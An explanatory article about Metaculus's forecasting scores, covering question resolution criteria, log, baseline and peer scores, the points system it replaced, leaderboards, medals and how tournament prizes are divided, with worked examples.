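Manifold used AI to summarise these explanations on the question page, and one summary was confusing. It allowed a model running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work as an agent, but the next sentence ruled out agents. Another update the next day made the distinction clearer. This is a reason to have a person check AI-written text before traders or forecasters rely on it. Under Metaculus's guidelines, volunteer moderators review submitted questions, and there is no step for AI.

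### An AI-made song in the top 20

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus. Readers suggested all of the 2026 contest's questions, according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. In *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, the blog had asked them for questions with objective outcomes that people would know by the end of the year. For example, readers could ask whether Congress's approval rating would be above 40% on December 1, but not whether Congress would "do a good job".

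One result was a Metaculus question about whether an "AI-created song" would reach the top 20 of the Hot 100, Billboard's main US singles chart, before 2027. When 911 people had forecast on it, the community prediction was 26%.

Billboard's chart shows whether a song is in the top 20, but not whether it is "AI-created". A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether the phrase covered a human composition with an AI singer, lyrics that people had edited from an AI draft, or a song with a few AI-made loops in the backing tracks. The reader's estimate ranged from 80% to 5% depending on the answer. Another reader replied that the resolution criteria were on the question's page. Anyone who forecasts from the title alone, or quotes the 26% without checking the definition, could be thinking of a very different event.

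Two Manifold questions about AI-generated songs use different definitions. *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?* counts a song if AI generated or "significantly assisted" at least half of its audio content. *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* excludes songs with any human singing, songwriting or production.

If a person writes a song and an AI voice sings it, the stricter definition excludes the song, but the looser one requires someone to decide how much of the song is the voice. A song that AI generates entirely from a typed request clearly meets the looser definition. Under the stricter one, a trader could still object that the person who chose the best of fifty versions and adjusted the sound had helped to produce it. The stricter question's dates are also inconsistent, because its criteria end on December 31, 2026, but traders can choose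 answers as late as the second half of 2027.

Billboard's decisions also affect the outcome. The key factors on Metaculus's page include a music blog's report that Billboard had blocked an AI song from the Hot 100, and YouTube's plan to withdraw its data from Billboard's charts. Either could keep a popular AI song out of the top 20, so forecasters have to predict how Billboard will compile its chart as well as what people will listen to. The top-20 cut-off also matters. A separate Metaculus question about an AI-created song reaching any position on the Hot 100 stood at 61.6%, though with only 34 forecasters. If a song enters the top 20 on a chart that Billboard publishes in late December but dates to January, the answer could depend on which of the two dates the question's author chose.

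## How forecasts are scored today

Once an administrator decides whether an AI-created song reached the top 20, Metaculus scores everyone who forecast on the question. A forecast of 26% is neither right nor wrong, so the site's two main scores, the baseline score and the peer score, both start from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

### From a probability to a score

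Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to explain why the simplest scoring method fails. That method would score a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so someone who says 80% would get 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a fair die will land on six. She knows the chance is one in six, or about 17%. If she says 17%, she scores 0.83 five times out of six and 0.17 once, which averages 0.72. If she says 5%, she scores 0.95 five times and 0.05 once, which averages 0.80. She does better by giving a number she knows is wrong, and 0% would be better still. Under this rule, forecasters should say 0% for any event they consider less likely than not and 100% for any they consider more likely than not, which would leave the site with only yes-or-no answers.

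A proper scoring rule is one under which people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The log score, which is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability given to the outcome, has this property. A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% gets ln 1, which is 0. Lower probabilities give negative scores, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. For the die, the averages are:

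| Stated chance of a six | Average if paid the stated probability | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

With the log score, 17% comes out best. To see why this works for any event, let q be the forecaster's true belief and p the probability she states. Her expected log score is

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

If she raises p slightly, the first term grows at the rate q/p and the second shrinks at the rate (1 − q)/(1 − p). The two rates are equal only when p equals q, and at any other value she gains by moving p toward q.

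Other scoring rules are proper too. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, and Metaculus wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences. Suppose two people give an AI accident a 1% and a 0.1% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If the accident doesn't happen, the log score of the person who said 0.1% is better by only 0.009.

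*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) criticises the Brier score on different grounds, arguing that it puts too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. It also warns that judging people by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can penalise useful forecasts. If three in ten questions resolve as Yes, someone who forecasts 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve as Yes.

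### The baseline score

Log scores on yes-or-no questions are never positive, which many users found unintuitive. The baseline score rescales them so that a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100. For a binary question the formula is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to the outcome and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. Since log₂ 0.5 is −1, a forecast of 50% scores 0. Each further halving costs 100 points, so 25% on the outcome scores −100 and 12.5% scores −200.

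A forecaster who says 80% gets 100 × (1 − 0.32), or +68, if the event happens. If it doesn't, p is the 20% that she gave to No, and she gets 100 × (1 − 2.32), or −132. Metaculus works out what she can expect from different forecasts if she really believes 80%:

| Stated probability | Average she can expect | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +24 | +48 | −74 |
| 80% | +28 | +68 | −132 |
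| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |

If the event happens, the person who said 99% will have the best score in the table. A single question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts well. Since the slider stops at 0.1% and 99.9%, the best possible baseline score is +99.9 and the worst is −897. A forecaster needs nine correct forecasts at 99.9% to make up for one wrong one.

On a multiple-choice question with N options, the base of the logarithm is N instead of 2. With eight options, an even spread puts 12.5% on each and scores 0. Putting 50% on the right option scores +67, compared with 0 on a binary question. The worst score, for putting 0.1% on the right option, is −232, which is milder than the score for the same mistake on a binary question.

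Metaculus wanted a baseline score that people could reliably raise with time, effort and skill. It suits newcomers and people who like to forecast on everything, but it rewards choosing easy questions. A well-calibrated forecaster can expect +71 on a question where she is 95% sure and only +3 where she is 60% sure. Someone who predicts each week for a year that no company will announce AGI the following week can therefore earn a higher total than someone who forecasts very well on questions with uncertain outcomes.

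A positive baseline score, which means beating chance, is also weak evidence of skill by itself. Metaculus reported in 2025 that about 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve as No. Someone who forecast 30% on every binary question without reading any of them, and kept each forecast standing throughout, would average about +12. As of November 2023, the actual average on binary questions was +13. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, since many join late and get nothing for the time they missed.

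### Numbers and dates

When the answer is a number or a date, any exact value has a probability of practically zero, so Metaculus instead uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the correct answer. It scales the question's whole range to a width of 1, so a flat curve has a height of 1.

Take a question about a benchmark score that must lie between 0 and 100. A forecaster spreads half her probability evenly between 80 and 90, and the other half evenly over the rest. The first half covers a tenth of the range, so her curve has a height of 5 there and about 0.56 elsewhere. The formula is

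baseline score = 100 × (ln(height at the outcome) − ln(baseline height)) / 2

Both ends of the range are closed in this example, so the baseline height is 1. The forecaster gets about +80 if the answer is 85 and −29 if it is 60. When one end is open, Metaculus assumes that a forecaster with no information would put 5% of the probability beyond it, which lowers the baseline height to 0.95, or to 0.9 when both ends are open.

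Metaculus divides scores on continuous questions by 2 so that their average roughly matches that of binary questions, a choice it based on past scores. The published limits for continuous scores, −230 and +183, reflect this halving. The height of a forecast curve must stay between 0.01 and about 35. Half of 100 × ln 0.01 is −230, and half of 100 × ln(35/0.9) is +183.

The lower limit on height prevents forecasters from ruling out any part of the range completely. Metaculus divides the range into 200 slices, each of which must hold at least 0.005% of the probability.

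Only the height of a forecaster's curve at the actual outcome affects the score, so a near miss earns nothing extra. If an AI milestone arrives in 2034, a forecaster with a very narrow curve at 2032 can get the same terrible score as one with a very narrow curve at 2045. Many users found this counterintuitive when Metaculus surveyed them. The alternative, a "global" score, uses the whole curve and gives credit for being close. But many people found global scores unintuitive for curves with two peaks, such as the curve of the forecaster who expects AGI around either 2030 or 2044. Both kinds of score are proper. The survey showed no strong preference between them, and Metaculus kept its existing method.

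### The peer score

The peer score removes most of the advantage of picking easy questions by comparing forecasters with each other:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the other forecasters)

If everyone gives an obvious event a 99% chance and it happens, everyone's peer score is 0. The peer score replaced an older relative score, which compared people with the median forecast. Metaculus credits the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere with the idea that led to the peer score.

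At any given moment, the peer scores on a question add up to zero. Alex's score includes his log score minus Cedar's, and Cedar's includes the same difference with the opposite sign. Both differences are divided by the same number of rivals, so they cancel out, as they do for every other pair of forecasters.

The formula is still proper because a forecaster who misreports her belief changes only her own log score, as long as the others don't react to her forecast.

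The *Scores FAQ* has listed the limits for binary questions as ±996, but that figure comes from base-2 logarithms. The formula uses natural logarithms, which give ±691. The limits for continuous questions are ±408, which is half of 100 × ln(35/0.01), or 816. This means that Metaculus halves those peer scores too, although the printed formula leaves this out.

### Alex, Bailey and Cedar again

The question in the five-day example from the beginning resolves as Yes. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% until she withdraws after Wednesday, and Cedar forecasts 20% from Tuesday on.

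The baseline scores are simple to calculate because each person has only one forecast. Alex's 80% scores +68 on each of the five days, so his average is +68. Bailey's 60% scores +26, but only on three of the five days, so her average is +16. Cedar's 20% scores −132 on four of the five days, so the average is −106. Metaculus lists −68 for Cedar, which doesn't match its formula.

The peer scores change as forecasters join and leave. On Monday the only forecasters are Alex, whose log score is ln 0.8, or −0.223, and Bailey, whose log score is ln 0.6, or −0.511. The difference is 0.288, so Alex gets +28.8 and Bailey gets −28.8. On Tuesday Cedar joins with a log score of ln 0.2, or −1.609. Alex's log score is 0.837 higher than the average of Bailey's and Cedar's, which is −1.060, so Alex gets +83.7. After Bailey leaves, Alex is compared only with Cedar.

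| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +28.8 | +83.7 | +83.7 | +138.6 | +138.6 | +94.7 |
| Bailey | −28.8 | +40.5 | +40.5 | 0 | 0 | +10.5 |
| Cedar | 0 | −124.2 | −124.2 | −138.6 | −138.6 | −105.2 |

Each column adds up to zero. Metaculus's own totals, such as +96 for Alex, differ slightly because it rounds each day's share before adding.

Bailey's forecast was the same on Monday and Tuesday, but her peer score rose from −28.8 to +40.5 because someone with a worse forecast had joined. Alex gained 55 points on Thursday because Bailey, whose forecast was better than Cedar's, had left. Their baseline scores for their standing forecasts didn't change.

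### Averaging over time

The example uses whole days, but Metaculus works with exact times, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts a twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day. Any time without a standing forecast counts as zero.

A forecaster scores zero for any time when she has no forecast on a question. Under the baseline score, this is a reason to join early, because a forecast of 50% also scores zero and anyone who knows something useful should expect to do better. Under the peer score, zero is the average of the people who are forecasting, so someone who expects to do worse than they do can protect her score by not forecasting. If she does forecast, she still gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

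Metaculus averages scores over time because it wants forecasts that people can consult on any day, and averaging gives forecasters a reason to keep theirs up to date. It admits that this method has a drawback. If a new AI model comes out and a forecaster doesn't have time to update for a month, her score drops even if her judgement is excellent, so the scores partly measure diligence.

### Questions that resolve early

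Forecasters sometimes complain about getting a small score when they were right. This is usually because of a rule Metaculus calls score truncation. If a question resolves before its scheduled close, the remaining time is still included in the average, with a score of zero.

Metaculus's example is "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Suppose the question is open for three years and a landing takes place after one year. Someone who forecast 80% throughout that first year gets +68 for it and zero for the other two, an average of about +23.

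Leaving out the two empty years would encourage forecasters to exaggerate, though it might seem fairer. The question can resolve as Yes at any time but as No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged only up to the landing, a first-year forecast would make up the entire score if people landed that year, but only a third of it if they hadn't landed by 2030. A forecaster could therefore gain by saying 99% in the first year, whatever she believed. If people landed that year, she would get the full reward. If they hadn't landed by 2030, the penalty would be averaged over three years, and she could have lowered her forecast for the last two.

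Metaculus calculates the effect for another question, whether a man called Alex will be fired this year. He has a 20% chance of failing a review this week, in which case his employer will fire him at once. If he passes, there is still a 5% chance that he will lose his job at the end of the year. An honest forecaster says 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. A dishonest one says 99% this week and then 5%. Their expected baseline scores are:

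| | Honest forecasts | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the time after an early resolution | +36 | +68 |
| Counting that time as zero | +56 | +48 |

Without truncation, if Alex loses his job in the first week, the dishonest forecaster gets +99 and the honest one gets −106. If he keeps his job all year, the dishonest forecaster finishes only 12 points behind, because she scores badly in just one of the 52 weeks. With truncation, the first week always counts for 1/52 of the score. The dishonest forecaster's reward for an early firing shrinks to +2, which is too little to make up for what she loses if he keeps his job.

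Metaculus makes an exception when the timing of an event has nothing to do with its outcome. For a question on whether a rocket launch will succeed, it can retroactively move the closing time to just before the launch, so that an early launch doesn't hurt anyone's score. Metaculus doesn't allow this for an election that a government can call when the polls look good, because the date then gives information about the winner. If a question's text says the closing time will be moved in a case where that would distort the incentives, administrators ignore that provision. A question on whether a company's next AI model will beat some benchmark score at release is closer to the election than to the rocket launch, because the company can delay the release until the model is good enough.

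### Scores at a single moment

A spot score uses the same formulas but is calculated only from the forecasts standing at one time, by default when Metaculus reveals the community prediction. A person with no forecast standing at that time gets nothing, and later updates don't affect the score.

This solves two problems with averaging. People who make one careful forecast don't lose out to those who check the site every day, and nobody can benefit from copying the community prediction, because it is still hidden. Copying works quite well otherwise. In 2023, Metaculus conceded to a commenter that someone who always copied the community prediction would get a high baseline score, though hidden periods reduce the problem somewhat.

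The disadvantage is that a spot score doesn't reflect anything a forecaster learns afterwards. On a question about AI that runs for ten years, a spot score from the first week measures how well she forecast ten years ahead, but not whether she noticed in the eighth year that things had changed.

In its tournaments for AI systems, Metaculus takes the spot score when the question closes. It also uses a head-to-head score, which is a spot peer score with only two participants. Metaculus combines many of these comparisons into a skill score for AI models, to rank models that answered different questions. The skill score's zero point is arbitrary, and Metaculus set it at OpenAI's GPT-4o.

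### Who else took part

A peer score shows only how well a forecaster did relative to the others on the same questions. Metaculus reports that the community prediction, scored as if it were a forecaster, has an average peer score of 12.9 and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. An average of about 13 is therefore very good on the main site, but it might be easy to get in a tournament full of weak bots.

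The community prediction scores above zero, even though peer scores average zero, because it is a median. One bad forecast can greatly lower the average log score but hardly affects the median. On Tuesday in the example, the median forecast was 60%, while Cedar's 20% pulled the average of the three log scores down to the equivalent of a 46% forecast. The community prediction would therefore have scored +27 against the three people whose forecasts it combined.

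The results from early 2026 show how hard it is to compare peer scores across different groups of competitors. The bot manticAI averaged 16.0 against other bots. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pro Forecasters together on the 99 questions that both groups had received, manticAI averaged 12.9. But the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, rose from 18.9 to 20.5 against the stronger competition. The 99 questions were only a third of the tournament, so both the questions and the competitors had changed, and the averages can't separate the two effects.

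A proper score on each question also doesn't guarantee that forecasters will be honest in a contest with many questions. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticised Metaculus tournaments from before the peer score. If only the top few places win money, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky. They also argued that the tournaments discouraged people from sharing information. Metaculus has since changed how it awards prizes, but the second problem is hard to avoid when forecasters are scored against their rivals. On Tuesday, Alex could have posted the evidence behind his 80%. If he had persuaded Bailey and Cedar to match him, the community prediction would have risen from 60% to 80%, and his own peer score for the day would have fallen from +84 to zero.

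## The earlier points system and why it was replaced

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked its forecasters mainly by Metaculus points. Forecasters gained or lost points on each question, so a "top Metaculus forecaster" in 2021 was usually someone with a high running total.

In an old explanation of the points system, Metaculus lists four aims. An honest forecast should earn the most points on average. Forecasters as a group should gain points when the group was right. Someone who correctly disagreed with everyone else should earn a lot of points, and one wild forecast shouldn't change other people's scores much. The designers tried to meet these aims by adding two formulas together.

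### The formula

Metaculus gives the points that a forecaster was earning at any moment on a binary question as

points = a × L + b × B

The first term is the absolute part. L is log₂(p/0.5), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 50% gets 0. Multiplying L by 100 gives today's baseline score.

The second term, B, is the relative part. Metaculus treated each forecaster as having made a small bet with every other forecaster, at odds set by the other person's forecast. If the other person forecast 30%, anyone above 30% was betting on Yes, and won 0.7 if the event happened or lost 0.3 if it didn't. Anyone below 30% was betting on No, and won 0.3 if the event didn't happen or lost 0.7 if it did. How far apart the two forecasts were made no difference. B is the average result of these bets, apparently doubled, since Metaculus gives its range as −2 to 2 and a single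 bet can't win or lose more than 1.

The weights depend on N, the number of forecasters on the question:

a = 45 + 15 × log₂(1 + N/30)

b = 30 × log₂(1 + N/30)

With 30 forecasters, a was 60 and b was 30, while with 210, both were 90. Popular questions were therefore worth more points, and bets made up a larger share of their scores.

Take a question with 30 forecasters, where half of a forecaster's rivals say 30% and the other half say 70%. If she says 80% and the event happens, L is 0.68, which gives her 41 points. She also wins 0.7 from each rival at 30% and 0.3 from each rival at 70%. That averages 0.5, or 1 after doubling, and adds 30 points. The table compares her with someone who says 50%:

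| Forecast | Absolute part if Yes | Relative part if Yes | Total if Yes | Total if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +41 | +30 | +71 | −109 |
| 50% | 0 | +12 | +12 | +12 |

Metaculus's own totals would have differed somewhat, because it fitted a smooth curve to the rivals' forecasts to save computing time. It then averaged the points over the question's lifetime, much as it averages scores now.

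Metaculus introduced that averaging in October 2016. According to its *New scoring system* (2016), the change was meant to reward people for being right early instead of "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". The drawback was that a last-minute forecast hardly counted, and Metaculus considered basing part of the score on the final forecast. It later did this with a 50% bonus, then dropped the bonus in May 2022 and multiplied points by 1.5 to compensate.

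### Points for taking part

In the example, the person who forecasts 50% gets 12 points whatever happens. Any forecast between about 44% and 56% would also have earned points either way.

These points come from the bets. Suppose there are only two forecasters, one at 30% and the other at 70%, and each bets at the other's odds. If the event happens, the one at 70% wins 0.7 and the one at 30% loses 0.3. If it doesn't happen, the results are reversed. Either way, they gain 0.4 between them, which is the gap between their forecasts. A bookmaker who gave both sides the better odds would lose money, but Metaculus could create as many points as it liked.

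The effect showed up on real questions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten listed the possible scores for one question in early 2021, when the community prediction was about 45%. A forecast of 50% would earn 13 or 18 points, depending on the outcome. Someone who believed the probability was 75%, and forecast that, could expect about 37 points. If every question had been scored like this one, a person who entered 50% on 200 questions without reading them would have collected about 3,100 points, while a better forecaster who earned 37 points on each of 50 questions would have collected about 1,850.

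The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered quoting Metaculus in his weekly coronavirus summaries, but the scoring put him off. Ross Rheingans-Yoo wrote up the objection, and Astral Codex Ten reported the dispute in March 2021. Both critics accepted that the points were proper, meaning that anyone who forecast did best by being honest. (By contrast, Sempere and Lawsen found that the rule at Good Judgment Open wasn't proper.) Mowshowitz and Rheingans-Yoo objected that the points gave people the wrong incentives about whether to forecast at all and how much work to put in. People who know nothing can expect to lose money on a real-money market, but they could still gain points on Metaculus.

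Forecasters could earn points with little effort by staying near the middle of the crowd. Scott Alexander made a stronger claim, writing that someone who spent a second picking "a random number" on each of a thousand questions would beat someone who spent an hour on one. Taken literally, this is probably wrong. On the question in the table, a forecaster who picked a number from 1% to 99% at random would lose about 20 points on average, because the absolute part of the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

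Aguirre defended the system in *A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule* (2021). As Alexander summarised the argument, Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so it should give them a few points for taking part, and they still earn far more by being right. People who only wanted points would do best to copy the existing community prediction, and copying it wouldn't make it less accurate. A commenter pointed out that people who forecast with so little effort won't come back when there is news, so their old forecasts then keep the community prediction from changing.

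Another commenter asked why Metaculus didn't use a subsidised market maker, a program that rewards people according to how much they improve the current forecast. The site could then have rewarded participation without rewarding people for repeating the existing forecast. But such a system scores each change against the previous forecast, so people who arrive after the forecast reflects the obvious information can earn very little. That would have worked against Aguirre's aim of getting many people to forecast on the same question.

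Some users instead calculated average points per question. One reported an average of 31.5, which put him 36th on an unofficial list. Averaging removed the reward for answering every question, but forecasters who joined questions late still got low averages because they earned no points for the time before they joined.

### Comparing with the median

In tournaments, Metaculus used a different measure called the relative score. It is the logarithm of a forecaster's probability for the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the median forecaster's. A forecaster scores 0 for matching the median and for any time without a standing forecast.

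The peer score, which replaced it, compares a forecaster with every other forecaster separately. The difference can be large, as it is on the Tuesday of the five-day example. The relative scores below use natural logarithms and are multiplied by 100 to match the peer scores:

| | Forecast | Relative score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | +29 | +84 |
| Bailey | 60% | 0 | +41 |
| Cedar | 20% | −110 | −124 |
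| Average | | −27 | 0 |

(The *Scores FAQ* defines the relative score using the median of the other forecasters. The table follows the worked example that Metaculus published for tournaments, which uses the median of everyone.)

Bailey did better than the average of her two rivals, but she gets no credit for it under the relative score because she is the median. The three forecasters' scores average −27, so a typical participant would get a negative score even after a reasonable forecast.

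The relative score does have the advantage of resisting outliers. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median would still have been 60% and Alex's relative score would still have been +29, but Alex's peer score would have jumped from +84 to +233. The designers of the points system wanted to avoid this kind of effect. The effect is much smaller in a crowd, where the same change by one of 100 rivals would add only 3 points to Alex's peer score.

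### Why Metaculus changed the scores

Metaculus announced the baseline and peer scores in November 2023, after surveying users and consulting top forecasters. It wanted scores that were simple, consistent and proper, and that identified real forecasting skill. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), a companion document, explained the trade-offs.

The main complaint about points was that they were hard to interpret. They mixed accuracy against chance with accuracy against other people, in proportions that changed with the number of forecasters. Someone with 10,000 points might have been excellent on 200 questions or mediocre on 1,000. The new system scores the two kinds of accuracy separately, so readers can decide which one they care about. The baseline score still rewards people for forecasting on more questions, but unlike points, it never guarantees a gain.

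Most forecasters had negative relative scores, because few people can beat the community prediction. Many found this demoralising, and Metaculus thought it kept people out of tournaments. The relative score also made it awkward to improve the community prediction. If a better method of combining forecasts had put Tuesday's figure at 65% instead of 60%, Alex's relative score would have fallen from +29 to +21, although his forecast and everyone's peer scores would have stayed the same.

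Metaculus tried several ways of ranking people by peer score. When it used each person's average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Changing the threshold changed how many questions the winners had answered, and anyone who missed it by one question was left out of the ranking. In 2023 Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 until a forecaster had 40. Under that rule, someone who averages +50 on four questions gets a ranking score of +5.

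Metaculus left other ideas for later. One was to score people only on their forecast at the end of the hidden period, as today's spot scores do. Another was to weight each question in a person's average by how long they had a forecast on it. Suppose someone averages +20 on 40 questions, then joins another halfway through and does equally well from then on. She gets only +10 for that question, because the first half counts as zero, and her average falls to 19.8. With the proposed weighting, her average would stay at 20.

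### How confident is a forecaster in her forecast?

A user commenting on the announcement doubted that the new scores would balance answering many questions against answering them well. Apart from the problem of people copying the community prediction, he objected that forecasters couldn't indicate how confident they were in a forecast.

A probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows about the question. A specialist may say 50% after a week of research on whether an AI company will release a model, and also say 50% on an election in a country she knows nothing about. On Manifold, she can bet a lot on the first question and very little on the second. On Metaculus, both forecasts count fully towards her average peer score. If she cares about that average, she may skip the election, even if her guess would have helped a little.

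The staff replied that they might let people exclude questions from their peer average. Forecasters would have to choose before their first forecast on a question and couldn't change that choice later, so nobody could hide a bad result. The staff added that the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had tried asking people how confident they were and abandoned it because it didn't work.

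Letting forecasters exclude questions from their averages would solve only part of the problem. The specialist could forecast on the election without risking her average, but she still couldn't show that she was twice as sure of one forecast as of another. People could also exclude every question they expected to find difficult, which would make their averages a worse measure of how well they forecast in general.

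In the 2021 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter writing on Metaculus's behalf warned that with enough measures, everyone can find one on which they do well. Since 2023, someone who claims to be a highly ranked Metaculus forecaster may mean either the baseline or the peer ranking, so it is worth asking which.

### Records from before and after 2023

When Metaculus made the change, it kept points and relative scores in a "Legacy scores" section on question pages, and in August 2026 its FAQ still linked to the points rankings. Metaculus also kept the relative score for tournaments that ended before March 2024 and for some that were running at the time.

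A points total can't be converted into the new scores because it doesn't show how many questions a person answered, how many rivals they had on each or what those rivals predicted. Even two points totals may not be comparable, because the bonus for a final forecast changed in May 2022. The old bonus applied only when a question closed before it resolved, so forecasts on questions that resolved early earned no bonus. After the change, those questions got the same 1.5 multiplier as all the others. Metaculus acknowledged that this would affect people who tracked their points per question.

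In April 2022 Metaculus switched its tournament scores from base-2 to natural logarithms, which made every score about 31% smaller without changing anyone's rank. A score of 1.0 copied from a leaderboard before the switch is equivalent to 0.69 after it.

Comparing baseline and peer results for both periods is safer. Metaculus also calculated its new rankings for past years and awarded medals back to the site's founding, so a forecaster's results from 2019 and 2025 can appear on the same scale. But the older results still reflect the incentives of their time. Someone who made hundreds of quick forecasts in 2019 to collect points, and never updated them, may have a poor peer average for that year. If her average is much better in 2025, she may have become a better forecaster, or she may just have stopped answering questions she didn't care about.

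## Leaderboards, medals and prizes

Metaculus ranks people on four public leaderboards: two for accuracy, one for comments and one for writing questions. Anyone near the top of a leaderboard gets a medal. Tournaments have their own leaderboards, with medals and usually cash prizes. A high rank can also lead to paid work as a Pro Forecaster.

### What each leaderboard measures

The baseline accuracy leaderboard adds up a forecaster's baseline scores. People who answer hundreds of questions reasonably well do best on it.

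The peer accuracy leaderboard suits people who concentrate on fewer questions. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, it ranks forecasters by the sum of their peer scores divided by the sum of their coverage, the share of each question's lifetime during which they had an active prediction. Metaculus postponed this weighting in 2023 and adopted it in 2024, so joining a question late no longer hurts a forecaster's average.

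If a forecaster's total coverage is below 30, Metaculus divides by 30 anyway. This rule replaced the imaginary questions it used to add. It also limits how much forecasters can gain under the new weighting by joining a question just after important news and withdrawing once everyone else has caught up. Someone who is present for only a tenth of each question needs 300 questions to reach a coverage of 30.

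Any ranking by average score gives forecasters a reason to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen proved this for the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should avoid every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it is worse than 0.16. The peer score reduces the problem by comparing her with other forecasters, who find the same questions hard. But someone who averages +20 still lowers her average by answering a question on which she expects +10.

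The comment leaderboard uses the h-index, which universities use to rate researchers. A person has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their comments have at least 10 upvotes each. A total of 100 upvotes gives an h-index of 10 if spread evenly over 10 comments, 2 if spread evenly over 50 comments, and 1 if all on one comment. To break ties, Metaculus adds a fraction for progress toward the next whole number.

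Metaculus scores question writing by counting the people who forecast on each question in a calendar year, dividing by ten and calculating an h-index from the results. An author with 20 questions that each attract 200 forecasters a year scores 20 every year, even if she never writes another. This rewards long-running questions, including those about AI, but the score depends on popularity, so a badly worded question can raise it too.

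### Periods and medals

For the accuracy leaderboards, Metaculus sorts questions into periods of one, two, five, ten or more years. A question belongs to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close, provided it also resolves within 100 days of the period's end. A forecaster who wants a medal soon is therefore better off with questions that close by December, because a twenty-year question about AI will take many years to count toward one.

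A question stays in its original period even if it resolves early. Metaculus explains why with an example of ten five-year questions, each of which has a 50% chance of resolving as Yes this week and will otherwise resolve as No after five years. An optimist who predicts 99% on all ten looks brilliant next week, when five have resolved as Yes, but very bad five years later, when the other five resolve as No. Many AI questions work like this, because a question about whether a system will reach some milestone before 2030 can resolve early only as Yes. If early resolutions counted toward the current year's medals, people who expect fast progress would get credit before the questions they got wrong had resolved.

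The top 1% on a leaderboard get gold medals, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. Metaculus considered giving medals to the top 10%, but some of those people seemed to have been lucky or to have put in little effort. For the accuracy medals, the percentages include everyone who made even one public forecast in the period, so medallists may have outranked some people who tried the site once and left. The first three always get at least gold, silver and bronze respectively, so in a tournament with 20 entrants, someone can get a bronze medal for finishing in the top 15%.

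Medals don't expire, though Metaculus may correct them if it finds a mistake. However, older medals count less toward the rank in a forecaster's profile. Metaculus gives 10 points for a gold medal, 4 for a silver and 1 for a bronze, and halves the points every year, so a two-year-old gold is worth 2.5 points, less than a new silver. A forecaster who stops taking part will therefore slide down the rankings, but her profile also shows the best rank she ever reached.

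### How tournaments divide the money

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament participants by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. It gives some questions less weight, usually because they are closely related to others in the tournament. Each person's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that sum:

share = (own sum)² / (total of everyone's squared sums)

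Anyone with a negative sum gets nothing and doesn't count in the total. If only two people have positive sums, 300 and 100, their squares are 90,000 and 10,000, so they get 90% and 10% of the pool.

Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question. Someone who answers twice as many questions equally well doubles her sum and roughly quadruples her prize, if her share of the pool is small. Since June 2025 Metaculus has also withheld prizes below $50 and given the money to people with higher scores. If the winner gets $1,000, anyone with less than about 22% of the winner's sum gets nothing.

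The older rule used the relative score, which compares a forecaster with the median. Metaculus added up these scores and calculated

take = coverage × e^score

and each person's prize was proportional to her take. Metaculus (2022) works through a three-question tournament with a $1,000 pool. A forecaster with a score of 1.85 and 75% coverage wins $779. Another scores −0.23, slightly worse than the median, and still wins $108 because her coverage is 83%.

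The two rules can give similar results or very different ones. This table shows how two people would split a pool, with equal coverage and with the totals divided by 100 for the older rule:

| Totals | Older rule | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 and 100 | 88% and 12% | 90% and 10% |
| 1,000 and 800 | 88% and 12% | 61% and 39% |

Under the older rule, prizes depended only on the gap between forecasters' totals. In a long tournament, luck can easily produce a 200-point gap between two equally good forecasters, and the one with the higher total would have taken most of the money.

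### Does honest forecasting still pay?

A proper score rewards honesty on each question, but a prize for finishing near the top may not. A forecaster who agrees with the crowd can't pull ahead of it. If she instead makes a surprising forecast and it comes true, she may win. If it doesn't, she is no worse off finishing last than tenth.

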